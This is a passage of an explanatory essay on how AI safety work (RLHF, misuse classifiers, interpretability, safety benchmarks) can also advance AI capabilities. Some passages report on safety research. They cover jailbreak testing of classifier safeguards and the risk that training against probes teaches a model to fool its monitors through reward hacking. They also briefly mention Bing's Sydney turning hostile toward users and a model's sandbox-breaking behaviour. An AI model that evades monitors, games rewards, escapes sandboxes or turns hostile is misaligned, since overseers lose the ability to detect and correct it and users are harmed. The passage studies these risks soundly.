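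One commenter doubted that companies could spend such sums so quickly. If a large company invested $50 billion in a year, paid each person $300,000 and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries, it would need about 55,000 people working on AI. The commenter estimated that such a company employs 100,000 to 200,000 people in total, and thought $50 billion across all the major companies was more realistic for 2023. An extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase on that total, so the percentage depends heavily on what counts as AI investment.

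In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and so brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). This is compatible with his estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT, because ChatGPT also depended on many other people's work and on OpenAI's decision to release it.

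### How much of that was due to RLHF?

The two men agreed much less about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. The best comparison was between two models OpenAI had already offered to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Both came from GPT-3.5, which was already more capable than GPT-3, so Habryka was wrong to call RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

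Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which 003 was only modestly better. A commenter who used the models most days had noticed a big improvement from GPT-3 to 002 and a much less obvious one from 002 to 003. Another, who had run small Turing tests (which check whether a program can pass for a person in conversation), found 002 unimpressive and ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue. Others noted that OpenAI might have changed the training data between the two models, so even this comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

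Christiano gave more weight to the product. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public and made it easy to try. Many people had not noticed how good language models already were, and they were bound to find out eventually, perhaps when GPT-4 came out. He thought ordinary supervised training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka doubted this. He thought good example dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control, including over controversial answers. He considered controversial answers the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, while Christiano thought their underlying models had just been much weaker.

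Microsoft's Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, then seemed to provide a test. Soon after its release in February 2023, it became hostile towards some users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. On that assumption, Habryka called Sydney economically unviable and concluded that RLHF had mattered a lot. Someone replied that poor training was to blame instead. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, though neither had been trained with RLHF. The case is weak evidence for either side because the discussion relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained the model.

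Two other comments help explain the disagreement. One pointed out that average scores on ordinary test questions reveal little about how a chatbot will behave when many people try to make it misbehave. The other was a guess that supervised training and RLHF differ only modestly in how well they produce good answers, but more in how well they avoid bad ones. If that guess is correct, Christiano could be right about the quality of a typical answer and Habryka about what a company needs before it releases a chatbot to millions of people.

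### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would gain less time than it seemed to. Without it, people would underestimate AI systems for longer, so progress would be slower at first but faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake. Researchers call the potential that goes unused in the meantime an *overhang*.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to spending. If a slowdown kept AI budgets small, they would have more room to grow suddenly later. He would therefore rather the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI progress by avoiding RLHF.

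The argument depends on when safety research is most productive. Christiano thought the great majority of effective safety work would happen once researchers had systems that were close to dangerous, because they could then study realistic cases of deception and reward hacking. An abrupt jump in capabilities would leave them less time with such systems.

A commenter replied that it would be better to slow down and then collectively decide not to rush forward, since an overhang becomes a jump only if somebody exploits it. They also doubted that more advanced AI would favour alignment, since reckless people could use it too. Christiano expected AI's help with research to speed up risks and alignment about equally, but still thought it was incredibly important to have nearly dangerous systems to study.

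The overhang argument is more convincing for public awareness than for spending. People can learn in an afternoon what a model can do, but a company that suddenly wants ten times as many chips may have to wait years for factories and power stations. A slowdown would therefore still gain some time. The risk of a later jump also has to be weighed against other harms of release. Habryka worried that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race, and that regulation would be harder with both Google and Microsoft heavily committed. Another commenter thought that large companies might welcome regulation if it hurt their smaller competitors more.

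Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also uses the word "overhang", but thinks that alignment work helps to create one. He argues that alignment researchers make superintelligent AI easier to develop commercially, and so help build up dangerous capabilities faster than the institutions responsible for safety can respond. He calls their work "market-supplied safety", and thinks the market provides far too little of other kinds, such as stopping the spread of dangerous technologies. Christiano was worried about a different gap, between what AI can do and what people realize it can do. An early release may narrow that gap while widening the one Nielsen is worried about, between what AI can do and what institutions can handle.

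### Safeguards that make a release possible

RLHF helped make chatbots attractive to the public. For the most capable models of 2026, safety research can also determine whether the public gets access at all.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, because such models are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. By June, about 200 organizations had access, up from about 50, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). That month, Anthropic judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Claude Fable 5.

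The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. Anthropic accepted that its cautious classifiers would also flag harmless requests because it wanted to release the model quickly.

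Better classifiers can block fewer harmless requests. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cyber and biology safeguards, which is what "allows us to make it available to all users", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organizations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which lacks some of those safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic considered its safeguards just as robust. Blocking fewer requests makes the model more useful to biologists and programmers with harmless questions.

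These safeguards let Anthropic sell everyone a model that it would otherwise have offered to only a few hundred organizations. They have no capability externality in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense, and if anything they make Fable less capable than Mythos in cybersecurity and biology, but the extra revenue can fund research. To estimate the leak, we would need to know how much more Anthropic earned than it would have by selling a weaker model to the same customers, and how much of the difference it spent on research.

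One of Fable 5's classifiers may even slow the spread of capabilities. It screens for *distillation*, in which somebody trains a competing model on Claude's answers. If it works, competitors gain less from a general release.

### What the developers' policies require

Developers of the most capable models publish rules about when they may release them. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold for dangerous capabilities once it had put safeguards called ASL-3 in place and done a follow-up assessment. Anthropic's page about the policy (2026) reproduces its 2024 plans for these safeguards, which included limits on access, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. A researcher who improved such a classifier therefore helped meet a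 published condition for release.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections for models that pass its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and turned some stronger protections into recommendations for the whole industry. It also removed references to cyber operations. Anthropic therefore seems to have decided separately on the cyber safeguards that helped make Fable's release possible, and someone who read only the policy might not have predicted how important they would become.

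OpenAI has a similar rule. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 version, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Competition can also loosen the rule, since Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one.

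In 2026, these rules affected training as well as release. After a security incident and early signs that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August while the company gathered more evidence of alignment, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitoring also added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. This is a counterexample to Critch's "almost always", at least in the short term, because tests for dangerous capabilities can give a developer a reason to slow down until better safeguards and evidence of alignment give it a reason to resume.

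OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* in The Indian Express, the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The general version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program to demonstrate an attack.

### What a reader could have foreseen

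Some people foresaw the direction of RLHF's effect. Habryka wrote that he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano doubting that the effect would be so large, because if it were, more capabilities researchers would have been working on RLHF, but Habryka admitted he might be misremembering. The InstructGPT results were public from March 2022, and a reader could then have predicted that OpenAI would use RLHF to make better products.

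The size of RLHF's commercial effect was much harder to foresee at publication, because it depended on OpenAI's decision to release a free chatbot, how the public received it, and how Google and Microsoft responded. Even after ChatGPT came out, Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of the speedup ranged from one to 16 weeks.

Developers now publish some of their conditions for release, which makes it easier to predict whether a safeguard will speed up or slow down capabilities. The gain still depends on demand and on governments. In June 2026, Anthropic called demand for Fable 5 "difficult to predict", even though it already had paying customers for its earlier models. It later had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives, which no one could have predicted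 by testing the classifiers.

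## Can learning how networks work lead to stronger networks?

Interpretability researchers publish explanations of how trained networks work, and people who design new networks can read them. The best-documented leak of this kind began in 2022, when Anthropic published a study of how language models continue patterns. Researchers who wanted a more efficient design for language models soon based a test of their own ideas on it.

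### Induction heads

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all are *transformers*, networks in which a mechanism called attention lets each token draw information from the tokens before it. Each layer has several attention heads, and different heads draw different kinds of information.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a pattern. Suppose a model has to predict what comes after

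A B C D A

An *induction head* makes B more likely, because B followed A the last time. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The B now carries a label that means "comes after A".
2. At the final A, the induction head searches for a token with that label. It finds the B and raises its probability.

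The rule works for any A and B, even pairs that never appeared in the training data. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation.

This trick may matter a great deal for *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to better predict later tokens. In-context learning lets a user teach a model a task by putting a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. They analysed 34 transformers and found that induction heads form early in training, just when in-context learning suddenly improves. When they changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching off the heads removed much of the in-context learning.

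They proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size, but their evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds some causal evidence. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance on an artificial pattern task when all their induction heads were switched off. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

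Olsson and colleagues gave safety reasons for their work. They hoped reverse-engineering models would help people deal with current safety problems and anticipate new ones. They also pointed out that in-context learning makes a model's behavior harder to predict after a long text.

### From a finding to a design

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one. *State space models* avoid this by carrying a summary of the text, called the state, from each token to the next:

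state after token t = A × (state after token t − 1) + B × (token t)

output at token t = C × (state after token t)

A, B and C are matrices that the model learns in training. The state stays the same size however long the text is, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse at language than transformers.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) wanted to know why. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, published nine months after the Anthropic paper, they introduced two small tests, which they said it had inspired. In the induction test, a special marker appears in a string of random tokens and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed the marker the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". Attention scored 100% on both. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the induction test, where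 guessing would score 5%.

Fu and colleagues concluded that the state space models could not remember the token that comes after a particular event or compare tokens in different places. They built a new layer, H3, to do both. One part of H3 stores recent tokens. When the 2 arrives, H3 multiplies it by a signal that shows whether the previous token was "a", so the 2 enters a longer-lasting memory only if it follows "a". A second multiplication retrieves the 2 when "a" appears again. H3 scored 100% on the induction test and 99.8% on associative recall.

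H3 also did much better on real text than the two older state space models. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 20.6, H3 had 21.0, and the older state space models had 24.0 and 24.9. When Fu and colleagues put two attention layers back into H3, it reached 19.6 and beat the transformer.

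But the state space model that had scored 7% on the induction test reached a perplexity of 19.8 when it too had two attention layers. The new layer therefore lowered perplexity by three points on its own but by only 0.2 points in a model that also had some attention, probably because the attention layers were already doing most of the recall.

Fu and colleagues credited the associative recall test to a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues. They took from Anthropic the argument that such small tests matter because the skills they measure might account for most in-context learning. They also adapted Anthropic's explanation of how two layers of attention solve the task.

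### Hyena and the cost of long texts

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) tried to do without attention entirely. They described their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder by using longer strings and more kinds of token. On strings of 131,000 tokens, Hyena answered 97.2% of the recall questions correctly, while H3 answered less than 1% correctly.

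They also justified looking for a replacement for attention by citing growing evidence, including Anthropic's finding, that language models use only a small part of what attention can do.

In their announcement, Poli and colleagues explained that it is hard to judge a new design before training it at great expense. Their small tests took a few minutes on ordinary hardware and partly predicted how well a design would do on real text. They called this their breakthrough. They also wrote that Hyena "would not have been possible" without several earlier lines of work, including Olsson and colleagues' research and other long-sequence models.

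For a text of N tokens, attention's computation grows in proportion to N², while that of H3 and Hyena grows in proportion to N log N. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens multiplies attention's computation by 4 and that of H3 and Hyena by about 2.15. On short texts, Hyena was slower than a well-optimized version of attention because it used the hardware less efficiently. It became faster somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and at 64,000 tokens it was 100 times as fast. With 355 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer on ordinary text with about 20% less training computation.

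This was a gain in general capabilities per unit of computing power, and the researchers said that interpretability had helped. But the models were very small, and many ideas that work in small models stop helping in large ones.

### The sceptics' verdict

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post about H3 and Hyena, called them a real example of a danger that had mostly been theoretical. But it predicted that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art.

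In 2023, Lawrence Chan replied that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before. As far as he knew, it had not led to any real advances, "especially not any that have persisted with scaling". He mentioned the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat hand-designed structure, and thought it applied to almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks. He also said H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction, because so few advances last that each case provides little evidence, though a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

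At the end of 2023, Chan's view of H3 and Hyena looked right. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models of different designs and found that the best models without attention still performed worse than those with it. On average, 82% of the gap came from failures to recall something from earlier in the text, such as a surname that had already appeared after the same first name, though only 6.4% of tokens required such recall. On those tokens, an attention model with 360 million parameters had a perplexity of 1.98, compared with 3.83 for a Hyena model of the same size. On all other tokens, the two were almost equal, at 10.62 and 10.75.

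H3 and Hyena had passed recall tests but still recalled poorly in real text. Arora and colleagues explained that the tests required only one recall per string, always in the same place and with few kinds of token, while real text requires many recalls at varying distances. They built a harder test that matched real text in these ways. They also found that adding a little attention, only where the text repeated itself, closed nearly all of the gap.

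*Zoology* has evidence both for and against giving Anthropic credit. Arora and colleagues wrote that designers had adopted associative recall as a tool because earlier researchers, including some at Anthropic, argued that it predicts in-context learning. But they also traced research on associative recall back to 1969, so people could have tested for it without Anthropic's work.

### What lasted

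In the same month, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) presented a state space model with up to 3 billion parameters that matched transformers twice its size on language. Gu and Dao said they designed its main new feature by "building on intuition" from two artificial tasks, one of which was the induction test.

In earlier state space models, A, B and C are the same for every token, so the model can't keep one token and ignore the next. Mamba calculates B, C and a step size from the current token, and the step size controls how much of the old state the model keeps. It can therefore store the token after a marker and ignore everything else until the marker appears again. Mamba solved the induction test on strings of more than a million tokens, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to N.

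Here the induction test clearly influenced a design that worked. But Gu and Dao connected their method to the gates in older recurrent networks, and noted that others had already tried special cases of it. The main obstacle had been speed, because letting the matrices vary rules out the fast training method earlier models used. Gu and Dao solved this without help from interpretability, using an algorithm suited to modern chips.

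By 2026, developers were using related layers in very large models, usually mixed with attention. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a layer from the Chinese company Moonshot AI called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). For each new token, KDA looks up the value its memory holds for that token's key and adds the difference between the new value and the old one. If the memory links "a" to 2 and the text now links "a" to 5, KDA adds 3. Old information also fades, at rates that vary across the memory.

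In July 2026, Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, which uses KDA and was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. It has three KDA layers for every layer of more standard attention, according to arxiviq's summary in *Kimi K3*. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), estimates that the model gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training resources as its predecessor, K2. But it attributes the gain to several changes together, including a new way of connecting layers and better data, so KDA's share is unknown.

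Mixed designs have therefore lasted at scale, contrary to what the LessWrong post expected. But with each generation of models, it gets harder to tell whether interpretability deserves credit. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists H3 with two attention layers first among earlier mixed designs. The Kwai researchers therefore knew about H3, but people cite many papers that had no effect on what they built. To show that interpretability influenced a design, we would need evidence that the designers made a choice because of the finding, and ideally that they would have chosen differently without it.

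Some later designers gave other reasons for their choices. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the model's developers adopted KDA because replacing an older layer with it in test models reduced loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2–6 percentage points. The researchers who trained the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo Hybrid wanted to know whether mixing two kinds of layer lets a model do things that neither kind can do alone. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), attention in such a model is good at looking things up, while the other layers, which need less computation, track a situation as it changes.

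That division of labour limits how much credit induction heads can get. The original tests were meant to help layers that use less compute do recall without attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes recent frontier models that use such layers, and all of them keep some form of attention, either in a few full-attention layers or in layers with attention over a limited window. The idea of mixing the two kinds of layer didn't come from Anthropic's finding either, since Fu and colleagues compared H3 with an earlier mixed model.

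There is good evidence that interpretability research influenced H3, Hyena and Mamba, because their designers all described how they used the induction test. It plausibly influenced the largest models of 2026 too, but there is no good estimate of how much. Chan was right that H3 and Hyena would not last, but too quick to conclude that their influence would end with them.

In March 2022, a reader of the Anthropic paper could have guessed that people designing alternatives to attention would test them on induction, because it was a simple skill that seemed to account for something valuable. The reader could not have known which designs would work or how much they would save.

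### Interpretability as a training signal

A developer can also use interpretability directly in training. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a method that uses a network's internal activity as a source of rewards. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had anticipated something similar in 2023, when he wrote in a contribution to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that RLHF assisted by interpretability could easily improve both capabilities and alignment. He thought it was worth testing whether this would work or just break the interpretability techniques and make failures harder to notice.

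*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations are hard to train away because checking each claim takes a person or a capable model with web search. But a network's internal activity often contains information about whether a claim is likely to be true, even when the model doesn't use it in its answer. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on that activity, can extract this information with little compute.

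The team worked with Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters:

1. Gemma answered questions that call for long, factual answers. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them with web search.
2. The team trained one probe to find claims in Gemma's answers and another to estimate the probability that a claim was false.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, the team asked Gemma, in a separate conversation, to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it.
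4. Gemini graded examples of these responses, and the team trained two more probes to predict its grades, one for withdrawals and one for corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning then trained Gemma to write responses that earned a high reward from these last two probes.

The reward was a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

An untrained copy of Gemma judged clarity and relevance. If these and the probe score were all on a scale from 0 to 1, a clear and relevant correction with a probe score of 0.8 would earn a reward of 0.8, but an equally clear one with the same probe score that was only half relevant would earn 0.4. The team also aimed for 60 corrections for every 40 withdrawals, so that Gemma would learn to do both.

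### What the training changed

The headline result was 58% fewer hallucinations, but only part of this came from a change in Gemma itself. Of every 100 hallucinations the original model would have produced, training prevented about 10. Another 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections into the answer as Gemma was writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system fixed another 13 directly. For each fix, Gemma wrote 32 possible responses, and the probes helped choose the best one.

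Much of the benefit didn't require the new training. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% in the original Gemma. With corrections inserted, about 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were hallucinations, but it caught only 56% of all hallucinations.

When the system inserted no corrections, Gemma made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not simply learn to say less. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers from the two versions and preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

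Gemma's general capabilities hardly changed. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other tests changed by at most one point. Goodfire's announcement, *Features as Rewards*, describes this as "no degradation on standard benchmarks", which leaves out the drop on MMLU. The tests may also have missed some changes. The original Gemma scored 23.3 on the mathematics test MATH in Goodfire's set-up, while Google had reported 83.8, so the set-up didn't capture most of the model's mathematical ability.

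The savings were much larger. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps of training. They estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The announcement instead gives about $2,500 for the whole training run of 360 steps. The saving is large by either figure, although a developer would also have to pay for the labels that train the probes.

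This is close to Hendrycks and Mazeika's model B, which is safer but no more capable. But a developer could replace the objective with another property, as long as the network already represents it and there are enough labelled examples to train a probe for it. Prasad and colleagues suggest using the method to reduce flattery, or to make code or reasoning shorter without making it worse. Shorter code and reasoning would be useful to any company that pays for its models' computing power.

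The method could be especially attractive for tasks where no program can check the answer. When the team used the probes to choose the best of 256 responses, the choices succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's own ratings. A probe can help a developer make better use of the knowledge a network already has, but it can't add to that knowledge.

### Does training against a probe spoil it?

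Safety researchers use probes to monitor models for signs of deception or harmful intent. A common objection to training on a probe's output is that the model may learn to hide the signal while continuing the behaviour. If that happens, the model will appear to have improved, and developers will have lost a way to detect the problem.

Goodfire replied that its set-up removes the easiest way for this to happen. During training, the reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by changing the text it writes, not by rearranging its own internal activity.

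The team then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activity, and they did. When the team used the probes to choose among responses, the rates of successful corrections and withdrawals were about the same whichever model's activity the probes read. This is the relevant test because training had optimized against these probes. The two monitoring probes had never supplied a reward, so there was less reason to expect them to fail.

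The reply is convincing for this experiment, but it doesn't settle the general question. Even with a frozen copy, a model can find text that fools the probes, so reward hacking is still possible. Prasad and colleagues checked the results with Gemini and audited examples by hand, but Gemini had also provided the labels for the probes, so its check could share the probes' mistakes. They accept that more training might teach a model to evade the probe. They trained one fairly small model for 360 steps, to fix a fault it had little incentive to hide.

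### Anthropic changes its priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a full account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to achieve, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language is progressing better. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

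The change suggests that the field has produced fewer general insights into networks than its founders hoped. If researchers can't yet fully explain how a large model works, they can offer less help to someone designing a better one. The most useful results so far are methods for reading particular information from a network, such as Goodfire's probes. Developers can use these without understanding the rest of the network.

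But this is only indirect evidence about leaks. Anthropic chose its priorities for their value to safety, and a finding can help designers long before anyone has a complete explanation. Induction heads are a small part of how a transformer works, and Olsson and colleagues could not show that their hypothesis held for large models.

### Does usefulness for capabilities grow with usefulness for safety?

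In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan conjectured that interpretability's potential to improve capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment, because better tools would provide insights that both alignment and capabilities researchers could use. If so, interpretability had done little for capabilities by 2023 mainly because it was not yet very useful for any purpose, and that modest record should not reassure us about later work.

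Another contributor to the post argued that proper alignment might require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2. Someone who understood that much could probably also see how to build a much better model, since developers had found the existing designs largely by guesswork.

But the conjecture is hard to test while both quantities are small, and there are counterexamples. Stephen Casper, another contributor, pointed out that many techniques that make networks easier to interpret also make them less capable. The ratio between the two kinds of usefulness also seems to depend on what researchers are looking for. A commenter on the LessWrong post about H3 argued that Anthropic's broad exploration of transformers had mostly helped capabilities, while narrower research on models' values had produced a new way to steer the models' behaviour.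 The commenter expected open-ended research to help capabilities more, because capabilities problems are easier and more people work on them.

Somebody replied that this doesn't follow. If there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add little, while a single workable method could be very valuable for a problem as hard as alignment. This is a good objection to both the commenter's argument and the conjecture, because how much an insight helps depends on what people could already do without it.

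The conjecture fits probes better than it fits general explanations. A probe can be used as a monitor or as a reward, and both uses depend on how accurately it measures a property, so improving the probe helps with both. The gain in capabilities still depends on the property. An accurate probe for deception would be very valuable for safety, but training on it might not improve a model's coding at all. A probe for correct reasoning steps could help with both safety and coding.

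There is little sign that the discovery of induction heads benefited safety in proportion to capabilities. It helped people design new architectures within a year, while its main benefit for safety was a better understanding of in-context learning, which researchers have found harder to turn into a safeguard.

Hobbhahn and Chan expected foundational insights to carry more risk than detection techniques such as probing, because such insights can lead to major changes in how people design and train networks. H3 and Mamba fit that expectation. *Features as Rewards* is an exception, because Goodfire turned a detection technique into a training method. By 2023, researchers had been training probes for years and RLHF was well known, so a reader could have predicted the combination, as Nanda did. The 90-fold reduction in the cost of rewards would have been much harder to predict.

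## What happens when safety datasets and benchmarks are used to build capabilities?

Safety researchers also publish questions, labels and tests, and developers can use these to build more capable models in three ways. They can train on labelled data. If a program can check the answers, they can turn a set of tasks into a practice environment for reinforcement learning. They can also compete for the best score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, without training on its questions. The public record is clearest for the third use.

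### GPQA

In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted it for experiments on *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisors don't fully understand. They hoped such experiments would help experts get truthful information from systems "that surpass human capabilities" (quoted in Ren, Basart and colleagues, *Safetywashing*, 2024).

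An experiment of this kind needs a supervisor who can't find the answer alone and a researcher who knows it. Suppose a chemist has to judge a model's answer to a physics question. If the chemist could look up the correct answer, the experiment would show little about supervision. If nobody knew the correct answer, the researcher couldn't tell whether the supervision had worked.

GPQA meets both needs fairly well. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, people with PhDs in the right field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting identifiable mistakes. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even after extensive web research. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

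Developers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Experts in each question's field agreed on the answer, while experts from other fields failed to find it after more than 30 minutes with full internet access.

Developers began using GPQA almost at once. In March 2024, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) listed it first among the benchmarks on which the new model Claude 3 Opus had set a record. Opus scored 50.4% on GPQA's Diamond subset, compared with 35.7% for GPT-4. Six months later, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, cited GPQA in its first sentence. o1 scored 77.3%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also recruited experts with PhDs to take the test, and o1 was the first model to beat them.

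The same announcement helps explain the demand. The best models scored so well on two older mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, that the results no longer separated them. GPQA was harder, had human scores for comparison and took almost no effort to mark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, chose GPQA Diamond as one of the first two tests for its benchmarking site.

By 2026, GPQA had stopped separating the best models too. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, one point, or about two questions, ahead of third place. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and its *GPQA Diamond* is now an archive. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses GPQA as its main example of a kind of test that models have saturated.

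A model that scores 96.3% gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong, so a human supervisor has very few mistakes to catch. Researchers can still run oversight experiments on GPQA by using weaker models or by instructing a strong model to defend wrong answers.

It is much harder to say how much GPQA sped up capabilities. A good test helps developers choose between training methods, and a famous one gives them a reason to care about the result. But OpenAI also tested o1 on mathematics and programming contests, and every large developer already wanted models that reasoned better. GPQA probably changed how companies demonstrated progress more than how much progress they made.

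### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified as part of its risk assessment. In 2024, its Preparedness Framework covered the risk that a model could act autonomously, and the ability to complete software tasks alone was a key part of the "Medium" level for that risk. OpenAI wanted to measure this ability with SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark from other researchers, but found that some of the benchmark's tasks were impossible and made models look weaker than they were.

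Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. Hidden tests check whether the edit solves the problem without breaking anything else.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people checking each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

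OpenAI repaired the test for use in risk assessment, but the repair also made it more useful for building capabilities. If a test underestimates a model, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. Such a test is also a poor guide for anyone trying to build a model that programs better. After the repair, developers began to report SWE-bench Verified scores routinely when they released new models.

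In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many faults had survived the review. Engineers examined 138 tasks that the earlier model o3 had not solved consistently, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests, for example, required a specific function name that the task never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

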